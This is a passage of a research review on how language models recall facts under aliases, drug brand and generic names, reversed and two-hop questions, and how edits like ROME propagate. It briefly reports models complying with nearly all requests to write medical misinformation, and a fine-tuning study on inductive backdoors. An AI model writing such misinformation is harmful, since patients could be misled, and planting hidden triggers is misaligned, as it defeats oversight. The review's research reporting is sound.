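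Some of that information is only spelling. A simple program that compared the two strings scored 93.3% on the same pairs. When Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, the program's score fell to 79.6%, while a classifier trained on Qwen's internal activity reached 90.8%. Qwen's internal activity therefore probably contains some information beyond spelling, although this could include how familiar each name is. It is unknown whether the same correction would help Pythia-12B.

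A model that knows a fact under one name may fail to recall it under another, even when it can link the two names. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter chemistry model could name 62 drugs from written codes for their structure. The model gave the right medical use for 40.3% of these drugs when the question contained the name, but for only 3.2% when it contained the code.

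### Other scripts and languages

Changing the script can matter as much as changing the name. When Gopal and colleagues wrote both names in Latin letters and left the question in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs instead of 8.5%. Part of the increase came from the model answering yes more often overall, but it also became slightly better at ranking true pairs above false ones. In a similar test with names in Malayalam script, it accepted 5.3% of the true pairs.

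Replacing Devanagari names with the Latin spellings that people actually use helped Qwen, apparently because those strings are familiar to the model. This fits the finding that an alias's own frequency matters. Qwen splits Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as Latin ones, but converting them automatically into Latin letters made them much shorter without reliably helping. These automatic conversions matched the spellings people use for less than 5% of names.

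Gopal and colleagues always supplied both names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examines the harder question of whether a fact learned in one language is available in another. Most comparisons between languages can't settle this, because a model may have read the same fact in both. The researchers controlled the training text so that it never mentioned the people and things in the test in Persian, then asked the model in Persian about facts it had learned in English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model with nothing to transfer, so some facts transferred but most did not.

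Training can reduce the gap between languages, but it is easy to misjudge by how much. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model with perfect accuracy is automatically consistent, so a method that only teaches more facts will also raise consistency. To separate the two effects, the paper compares methods only on pairs of answers with the same outcome: both right, one right or both wrong.

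*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but not the highest consistency. The method that improved consistency most did not carry over to questions that the model had to answer in its own words. A form of reinforcement learning that pooled rewards across languages carried over best, both to such questions and to languages outside the training set, but only when the starting model was already multilingual.

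## When does a model answer from the name and not from the thing named?

Pythia-12B may have called Mirror Kisses a singer just because the name sounds like a musical act. A model that relies on clues like this can wrongly answer a question it had answered correctly if a new name lacks the clue.

Medicines offer many examples. A drug has a generic name, which any manufacturer can use, and usually at least one brand name. Many generic names end in a suffix that marks the drug's class. Propranolol ends in "-olol", like other beta blockers (a class of heart drugs), but its brand name, Inderal, doesn't indicate its class.

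### Brand names in medical exams

In an early test, *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Physicians then removed questions where the swap caused confusion, such as when the brand name belonged to a cream but the patient was getting the drug through a vein, which left 726 questions.

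Of the 23 models tested, 21 did worse with brand names, and the average loss was about four percentage points. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The commercial models' scores are harder to trust, because GPT-3.5 unexpectedly beat GPT-4 on the original questions (97.3% against 92.0%).

The larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when given a list of options. So they had probably learned most of the equivalences, though picking a name from a list is easier than coming up with it.

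Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma, a large public training dataset, and found overlaps with 99% of MedQA's test set and 34% of MedMCQA's. If memorised wording were the main problem, changing the names should lower scores more on MedQA, where the overlap was larger. But most models lost more on MedMCQA. Llama-3-70B lost 11.5 points on MedMCQA and only 2.4 on MedQA. Perhaps a model that has memorised a whole question still recognises it after a word or two changes, in which case memorisation hid the weakness on MedQA instead of causing it.

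The evidence for memorised wording is better in models fine-tuned for medicine. One such version of Llama-3-8B scored 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. With brand names, the scores fell to 70% and 53%, so the improvement from fine-tuning shrank by about a third.

Brand names are also much rarer in training text. The median generic name appeared 136,682 times in Dolma and the median brand name 698 times. This rarity could explain some of the loss even if the model had memorised no questions, since RedirectQA also showed that answers depend on how often a model has seen an alias.

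*When helpfulness backfires* gives another example of models that can match drug names but don't use the match. It tested models with requests for medical misinformation that made sense only if a drug's brand and generic names referred to different drugs. Three GPT models complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. But a model inclined to comply might write the text even if it has linked the two names, so these results are better evidence about obedience than about recall.

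### Reading a drug's class from its ending

The World Health Organization standardises many drug suffixes, so a reader who has never heard of a drug can often work out its class. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested whether language models do the same. They made up names for nonexistent drugs, such as "dimicillin", by attaching real suffixes to invented beginnings, and asked ten models what these drugs were and whether they worked for particular conditions.

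The models often placed such drugs in the class their suffix suggests, and could even accept "tablecillin" as a medicine. They were more cautious about names with no real suffix, such as "dimiglimto", although two models specialised in medicine often accepted those too. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they were generally more cautious but also recognised slightly fewer real drugs.

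Guessing that dimicillin is an antibiotic is sensible. The mistake is to present the guess as a fact about an existing drug.

Mo and colleagues then measured how much models rely on suffixes for 653 real drugs. For each drug they compared four versions of the name. Here is an invented example, with the probability a model gives to the right definition:

| Version of the name | Probability of the right definition |
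|---|---|
| Real beginning, real suffix | 0.90 |
| Invented beginning, real suffix | 0.70 |
| Real beginning, invented suffix | 0.20 |
| Invented beginning, invented suffix | 0.10 |

The real name adds 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 to the probability. The suffix alone adds 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so its score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The beginning alone adds 0.10, for a score of 0.125. The remaining 0.125 appears only when both parts are present, so it is attributed to the whole name. Mo and colleagues average these scores over ten sets of invented parts and classify the drug by its highest score, if that score exceeds the next highest by at least 0.1. If the real name doesn't reliably do better than a wholly invented one, they record no signal.

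The next table shows how many drugs fell into each group for two general-purpose models. In the open task, the researchers used the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the drug treats some condition.

| Model and task | Mostly suffix | Mostly whole name | No signal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 384 | 34 |
| OLMo 3 7B, open | 80 | 172 | 334 | 67 |
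| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 250 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open | 110 | 187 | 258 | 98 |

Both models relied on suffixes more in the multiple-choice task. The wrong definitions there came from unrelated drugs, so knowing the drug's class was usually enough to pick the right one. OLMo gave the right definition the highest probability in 86.6% of trials with suffix-driven drugs and 88.2% with whole-name drugs. An ordinary multiple-choice exam would therefore hardly show whether a model knows the drug or only recognizes its suffix.

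More specific questions can expose when a model is answering from the name. When OLMo described antazoline, it gave the mechanism of another drug, naphazoline. It also credited seliciclib with the trials and benefits of other cancer drugs ending in "-ciclib". The researchers checked 70 responses that treated invented drugs as real, and in 79% of them they could trace claims to real drugs.

The models rarely mentioned the suffix when they explained their choices. Each of three models picked the right definition for 70 suffix-driven drugs but cited the suffix in at most three cases. Mo and colleagues therefore also looked for the suffix's effect inside the network. They copied the internal activity produced by a name with a real suffix into a run with a wholly invented name. This made the model more likely to give the answer the suffix suggests. The effect was strongest at the end of the drug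 name in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in later ones.

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes OLMo's large "no signal" group as the 51–59% of drugs for which the model showed little sign of specific knowledge. (Ai2 is the research institute that develops OLMo.) That fits the multiple-choice results, where OLMo was right on 23.8% of trials in this group, about what guessing would give. But a medical version of Qwen had no signal for 474 drugs in the open task because it treated almost any name as a real drug. Its answers about real drugs were usually right, so a model may know some of the drugs in its "no signal" group.

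Ai2 also reports that OLMo depended more on the suffix when a drug was rarer in its training data. The correlation was −0.21 in the multiple-choice task, but only −0.06 and not statistically significant in the open task.

This doesn't prove that missing suffixes caused the losses in Gallifant and colleagues' exams, because Mo and colleagues did not replace generic names with brand names. A direct test would check whether accuracy falls most for suffix-driven drugs after such a swap. It might also fall a good deal for whole-name drugs, because a high whole-name score means that a model responds to the exact string "zolpidem", and it may not respond the same way to "Ambien", a brand name for the same drug.

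### Names that mislead

A suffix like "-cillin" is a good clue, but the names of traditional Chinese medicines can be much less reliable. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 medicines from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. All the models got most of them wrong.

Some errors came directly from the name. One model listed only saiga horn for Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten ingredients. The name did not explain every error, though. Another model listed ten ingredients for Xinnaojian Tablets, whose only ingredient is tea leaves, and answered "no" when asked directly whether they contained tea. Models also defaulted to common herbs. One included licorice in 153 of its 220 answers, although only 55 of the medicines contain it.

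Li and colleagues conclude that models rely primarily on names. Their examples show that this happens, but they don't count how often. In the licorice answers, the models seem to guess whatever is common instead.

The models also had to verify lists of ingredients, half of which were wrong. Four models answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%, and a fifth nearly did the same. This bias towards "yes" would appear whatever the medicines were called.

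Giving one of these models the ten most relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised its score from 50% to 82%. It still accepted every correct list and now rejected 71 of the 110 wrong ones, but it approved the other 39.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to predict whether two drugs interact. One version's prompts gave only the drugs' names, while the other's also gave facts about each drug, such as which enzymes process it. They tested both versions on 556 drug pairs whose interactions had not appeared in the fine-tuning, then replaced both names with synonyms without changing anything else in the prompt. They excluded synonyms close to the original spelling.

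| Prompt | Same answer under both names | AUC with usual names | AUC with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 73.0% | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Names and facts | 84.6% | 0.771 | 0.753 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a pair with a recorded interaction than to a pair without one, so guessing would give 0.5. Since the only answers are yes and no, the first column of scores is also the model's consistency. The baseline for consistency is 50%, which is how often two coin tosses agree.

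When the model had only the names, changing them had a large effect on its answers. Adding the facts made its answers more consistent, but they still changed on about 15% of pairs, even though the facts were the same.

The model seems to rely on a drug's name mainly when the facts it has don't settle the question, and it isn't very accurate when it does. In a further test, Liang and colleagues replaced drug names with placeholders and looked at interactions in which one drug changes the amount of another in the body. When the records listed an enzyme or transporter that could explain the interaction, removing the names raised AUC from 0.878 to 0.893. When they listed no such link, removing the names lowered AUC from 0.602 to 0.557, while hiding the enzymes and other entities instead of the names barely changed it, at 0.606.

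### Does it matter how a name is split into tokens?

Names also differ in how many tokens they take up. "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" is two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12.

They then compared single-token names with similar names of two or three tokens. In prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessments and loans, they measured the probability of certain adjectives partway through the network. On average, single-token names moved two to three percentage points of probability towards words that fit the task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant. For hiring and medical assessments, the effect had reversed by the final layer.

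This experiment tested associations with names and did not ask for facts about a person. Nayeem and Rafiei also caution that single-token names may have appeared more often in training, which they could not measure. For drugs, Mo and colleagues found no significant link between suffix reliance and how a name splits into tokens. It would be premature to blame tokenization alone when models fail on aliases.

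### What a name can properly change

A name can be useful evidence about the person who uses it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) looks at which names chatbots use when they recommend mental health treatments. Among responses that mentioned sertraline under either name, 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to patients included the brand name Zoloft. Two other drugs showed the same pattern. This seems reasonable, since a patient may know only the brand name. Similarly, if a user writes "Zoloft", a model might reasonably reply in less technical language.

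Names can also indicate a historical period. Someone who asks about Constantinople is more likely to be interested in the Byzantine Empire than someone who asks about Istanbul. A model can take this sort of inference much too far. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

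Old bird names are evidence that a text is old, so the model had learned a real pattern. But someone who asks for a bird's old name still lives in the present. The experiment also changed the model through training, so it doesn't show that a single old name in a question would have the same effect.

In other cases, a model shouldn't act on what it infers from a name even if the inference is accurate. Nayeem and Rafiei cite a 2004 experiment in which employers called back applicants with names associated with White people about 50% more often than comparable applicants with names associated with Black people. A model that treats job applicants differently because of the race their names suggest is discriminating, even if it guesses their race correctly.

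A model may properly change its tone or level of detail when a user calls the same thing by a different name, because the best choice depends partly on who is asking. But the name shouldn't change an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, such as the active ingredient of Inderal or the safe dose for a given patient. If a model gives one maximum dose for propranolol and another for the same tablets under the name Inderal, at least one answer is wrong.

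That assumes the two names really are equivalent, which is less simple for medicines than for people. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian prescriptions, sensibly accepts another name for the same active ingredient, or a different salt that delivers the same active part of the molecule, but not another drug from the same class. By this rule, naphazoline is a wrong answer for antazoline even though the names look alike. The rule would have to be stricter for questions about dose, because a brand name can also specify a formulation. Inderal LA is a slow-release form of propranolol, so a model is right to give it a different dosing schedule from ordinary propranolol tablets.

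## Is the knowledge missing, or stored but not retrieved?

If a model answers a question about a drug incorrectly under both its generic and brand names, it may never have learned the answer, or it may have stored the answer but be unable to retrieve it. More training text would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

### 2,150 facts in 13 models

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to retrieve. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each: two encoding tasks that supply the original text, four ordinary questions (two direct and two reverse), and multiple-choice versions of those four. Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking and eight times without, for a total of more than four million answers.

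A model has encoded a fact if it passes either encoding task, but knows it only if it passes all four ordinary questions. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of the facts:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
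| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(The rows fall slightly short of 100% because a model sometimes answered correctly with thinking after failing both encoding tasks.)

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, they still failed on 11% and 12%.

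Part of this gap comes from the stricter test for knowing. But the lenient test doesn't explain the high encoding rates, because the strongest models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues required practically every response to be right. The source of the facts matters more, because developers are likely to give Wikipedia a prominent place in training. Encoding rates would probably be lower for facts from obscure sources.

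Larger Gemma 3 models encoded more facts and also recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. Without thinking, the 1-billion-parameter model recalled 6% of its encoded facts, while the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models recalled 24%, 37% and 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger mainly improves what it stores, not what it can recall. They point to the Gemma 3 models, where recall failures became more common as encoding failures became rarer. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest Gemma had encoded very few.

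Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones.

### Is the reverse link stored?

When answering without thinking, GPT-5 got 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions right on facts it had encoded. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The gap is far smaller than in the original experiments with invented celebrities, where accuracy fell to about zero. "Direct" and "reverse" refer to the order in one Wikipedia text, and a model may have read the same fact elsewhere in the other order. Some reverse questions also contain an extra clue. For example, *There's Still Tomorrow* was one of several films that premiered at the 18th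 Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question also has to name its director.

The published figures imply this breakdown of GPT-5's encoded facts, in percent:

| | Right on reverse questions | Wrong on reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on direct questions | 65 | 18 |
| Wrong on direct questions | 9 | 8 |

GPT-5 gets 65% of these facts right in both directions. This is closer to the 61% expected if success in the two directions were independent than to the 74% expected if it could directly answer every fact it could reverse. Kahana found a much stronger connection between the two directions in people's memory for word pairs. GPT-5's answers seem more like they come from two separate links, although random variation between responses also weakens the connection.

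Calderon and colleagues think that models store the reverse link but fail to recall it. Their main evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. With four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They argue that a model with no link from B to A should struggle with reverse questions in any format.

That doesn't follow. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and here it may not require a reverse link. One WikiProfile question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can take each band and recall who formed it, which is the order the original article uses. (It can also rule out Friends Again, since the question mentions it.) Lin and colleagues proposed the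 same explanation for their multiple-choice results.

Lampinen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model on reversed celebrity facts by comparing the probabilities it assigned to four names, without showing it the names. Guessing would score 25%, but the model scored near zero because it always gave higher probabilities to names it had practised producing in training. In Lin and colleagues' tests, which put the options in the prompt, models did far better than guessing after the same kind of training. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that having the name in the prompt helps, and that limiting the choice to a few candidates is not enough.

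The multiple-choice results therefore don't show that the model has stored a way of getting from B to A.

### Equal scores can hide changed answers

WikiProfile has two wordings of each ordinary question, one close to the original text and one more conversational. Calderon and colleagues compared the share of facts that models got right under each wording and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so neither wording is much harder overall.

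A model could still give different answers under the two wordings, because losses and gains can cancel out, as they partly did in Pythia-12B's answers about aliases. For example, a model could pass 1,600 of the 2,150 facts under each wording even if 200 facts changed from pass to fail and another 200 changed from fail to pass. To rule this out, the researchers would have to report how often the outcome changed for the same fact.

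The tests could also miss a modest difference. With 104 comparisons, the correction that Calderon and colleagues applied requires a p-value of roughly 0.0001 for a lone difference to count as significant. For pass rates near 75%, an ordinary comparison of two proportions would need a gap of about five percentage points to reach that threshold. Both wordings also use the same names, so the result isn't evidence about aliases.

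### Two facts for one alias

Suppose a model can identify the person behind 90% of the aliases in a test and answer 90% of the questions when they use the canonical name. If these abilities are independent, the model has both facts needed for an alias question for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the aliases.

Whether a model has stored a person's alias may not be independent of whether it has stored a given fact about them, since models tend to store more about famous people. But if a model lacks the alias in 10% of cases and the fact in 10%, it has both in at least 80%. If it correctly answers only half of the questions that use the alias, then in at least 30% of cases it has both and fails to combine them.

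A model can score highly without combining facts if it has read the answer next to the alias. Researchers therefore use invented facts, which they can keep in separate documents.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German, but the training text contained no examples of its answers. They then asked the models how Pangolin would reply to a question such as what the weather is like, and counted a reply in German as correct.

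When the training text repeated a single description of each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Paraphrasing each description in 300 ways raised its score to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and separate documents identified Latent as the company that had released Pangolin. The best model on this version, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%.

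The indirect name doesn't fully explain the 9% score, because scores were low even when the prompt named the chatbot. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked for them, so the difficulty was largely in acting on a description. Still, GPT-3 models sometimes linked the indirect name to the description and acted on it. With one version of the prompt, they answered in German most of the time when they saw only the indirect name.

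In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models' answers to questions rather than their behaviour. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on 243 other pairs.

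The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. They would have scored nearly 100% if they could combine any two facts they recalled, so this is a very clear failure to combine facts.

The failure was less complete when only one of the facts was new. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, such as that a woman's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked two-hop questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created her favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it had combined the two facts whenever it could recall both, it would have answered about 64% of the two-hop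 questions correctly, but it answered roughly 20%.

Models could also combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt, or when both had always appeared in the same training document. In the shared-document case, the models may not have combined anything, because a model that sees "Russ" and "Showing" in one document can learn to go straight from one to the other. Similarly, a model could learn to link an alias directly to the person's occupation from an article that mentions both.

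### Why stored facts fail to combine

One possible cause is the order of a transformer's layers. A model computes its answer layer by layer, so it must retrieve Russ's spouse before it reaches the layers that hold her birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order, so layer order alone can't explain accuracy at chance. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order by training only the early layers on marriages and only later layers on birthplaces, but accuracy stayed at chance.

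They suspect the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge, the entity that connects the facts. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay", but to look up her birthplace, it needs a representation of Hay like the one it has after reading her name. This resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model represents an entity differently as a subject and as an answer.

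*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides much more direct evidence. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and before fine-tuning they had known 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. Yet they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with just over half when the questions relied on the original facts. In between a quarter and about half of the errors, the models gave the answer to the first step, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

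Shi then replaced the model's internal activity at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge (such as "the country of citizenship of" the person) with the activity that the original model has when it reads the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This alone raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Using the activity for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the models could often do the second step, but fine-tuning hadn't given them the right input for it.

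Shi's remedy adds a term to the training error:

L_read = |h − e|² / |e|²

Here h is the model's internal activity at the end of the phrase describing the bridge, and e is the original model's activity at the end of "This is about Japan". The term is zero when the two match. Another term keeps the activity for the same phrase unchanged when it describes other people. Models trained this way answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, without being trained on any two-hop questions. This is strong evidence that the way a model stores a fact can prevent it from combining that fact with others.

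Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a different obstacle when they trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. It answered new two-hop questions correctly if the fact needed for the second step had appeared in such questions, but if that fact had only appeared individually, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

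The failure in this model came from the upper layers, not from its representation of the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues could replace that representation with one from another fact about the same entity, and the model still gave the right answer. When the model answers a single-hop question, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only turn the result into a word. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity isn't available until about the fifth layer, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which training on single-hop questions never taught them to do.

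Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, using the model's internal activity as input instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially. It also improved substantially in a looped model, which passes its output through the same layers again and can therefore use the lower layers' lookup twice.

The two obstacles together could explain why the models tested by Balesni and colleagues answered some questions correctly when one fact was new, but did no better than chance when both were. When a model is fine-tuned on two new facts, the bridge has the wrong form and the second fact is available only at the start of the computation. If one fact comes from pretraining, the model has probably used it as a second step before, which would leave only the problem with the bridge. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

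A model may be able to output that Jack Back is David Guetta without having a usable representation of David Guetta when it processes "Jack Back". Writing out "David Guetta" avoids this problem, because the name is then in the model's context like any other text.

### Bringing the facts into context

Putting facts in the prompt is the most reliable remedy in these experiments, but it requires knowing in advance which facts a question needs. Lampinen and colleagues got some of the same benefit through fine-tuning. They gave a model its whole training set in the prompt, asked it to write down what followed from each document, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The resulting models did about as well on reversals and simple deductions as models with the facts in the prompt, and sometimes better.

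Lampinen and colleagues' results also qualify the reversal curse. One of their datasets describes 110 connected categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the only model they tested, got some reversals right, though fewer than it did with the text in its prompt. The other facts in the dataset may have helped the model infer the reversals indirectly. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles might work out that an eagle is a bird from a separate statement that eagles have wings.

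In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) instead trained a model to reason about what it had learned before answering. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, showed it a few worked examples of useful reasoning, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On deductions that combine two facts, the model did about as well as one with the entire training text in its prompt.

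The habit also carried over to a second set of invented facts, which the model had learned but never practised thinking about. Adding written-out inferences for the first set did not measurably improve performance on the second. Thinking therefore has a considerable advantage, since nobody can write out every consequence of a large training set.

Reversals with no workaround remained difficult. On the invented celebrities, the model with ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The thinking model did better, but still much worse than a model given the facts in its prompt, and its accuracy on a single attempt was low.

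In one successful answer, the model was asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken and went through the names it had learned. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery a hoverboard racer, rejected both, and continued with other names. Every step goes from name to description, as in the training text. The same method could produce good multiple-choice scores, but here the model has to come up with the candidates itself. Chaudhry and colleagues had made this easier by training the model to produce random names from the list of only 120 people.

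### What thinking recovers in larger models

Thinking helped more in WikiProfile. It raised GPT-5's score on encoded facts by about 12 points for direct questions and 19 for reverse ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. This doesn't contradict the poor results on strict reversals, because real facts probably offer more indirect routes to the answer than invented ones, and the model may have read many of the real facts in both orders.

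Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistently right across eight attempts if they had been trained to think. This is evidence against the idea that thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck, because a model should then rarely be right on all eight attempts. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

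Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, rather than work out ones it never stored, and that seems right. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. The 40% to 65% is somewhat too high, because it includes facts that models got right by chance when tested again, and doesn't subtract those they knew without thinking but then got wrong with it.

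WikiProfile didn't test aliases, and thinking may help less with some of them than with its reverse questions. If a model has mostly read phrases like "David Guetta, also known as Jack Back", it has to reverse that association to get from the alias to the person before it can recall his occupation. It could go through musicians one by one and recall their pseudonyms, but there are far more than 120 musicians.

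## Why does an edited fact not carry over to other names and reversed questions?

After Shi fine-tuned models to change a person's citizenship, the models could state the new citizenship but still fail to use it in a further question. Knowledge editing is a more targeted way to change a fact in a trained model, for example to correct an error or bring the model up to date. The edit should also change the other statements that have to change with the fact, which researchers call propagation or ripple effects. In practice, edits usually carry over to rewordings of the same question and often to aliases, but seldom to much else.

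### How to change one fact

Locate-then-edit methods, a widely used family, first look for the weights that hold a fact and then change them directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

To find which weights to edit, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the representation of the name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They then repeated the run with the noise but restored one of the original internal states, to see how much of the lost probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought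 back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, and little came from attention, which brings in information from other tokens.

A feed-forward layer first turns the model's state at a token into a vector of activations, k, called the key. It then multiplies k by a weight matrix, W, and adds the result, called the value, to the state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that maps the key for "Space Needle" to what the model has learned about the Space Needle.

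Suppose we want to give the musician Prince a sibling he never had, Nicholas Carminowe. This is the running example in the benchmark RippleEdits, from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. ROME would make the edit in three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Prince", records the key at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average, k*.
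2. It searches for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "The sibling of Prince is" with "Nicholas Carminowe". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Prince is a" close to what it was before.
3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

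C is the covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. It measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller along the heavily used ones. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the fraction and gives v*, as intended. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### How much of the change reaches another name

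The same formula tells us what happens to an alias. If the alias has key k, the edit changes the layer's output for it by

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the whole change that the edited name receives. The second is a number, the share of that change that the alias receives, and it depends only on the two keys and C. If the model has learned that both names belong to the same person, this affects the share only to the extent that it has already made the keys similar.

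In an invented example, each key has two numbers. The first is 2 for every name, so that direction is busy, and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The edited name has the key (2, 3), so C⁻¹k* is (0.5, 3) and the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 10. For an alias with the key (2, 1), the numerator is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 4.

| Name | Key | Share with ROME | Share if we ignored C | Share with AlphaEdit |
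|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited name | (2, 3) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Alias | (2, 1) | 40% | 54% | 30% |
| Unrelated name | (2, 0) | 10% | 31% | 0% |

Dividing by C protects the unrelated name, but it also takes something away from the alias.

A share of 40% may not be enough to change the answer. Suppose the model prefers the old answer by 6 points under both names, and the full edit adds 10 points to the new one. The edited name then prefers the new answer by 4, but the alias gets only 4 of the 10 points and still prefers the old answer by 2. (In a real model, later layers process the value further, so the effect on the answer isn't simply proportional.)

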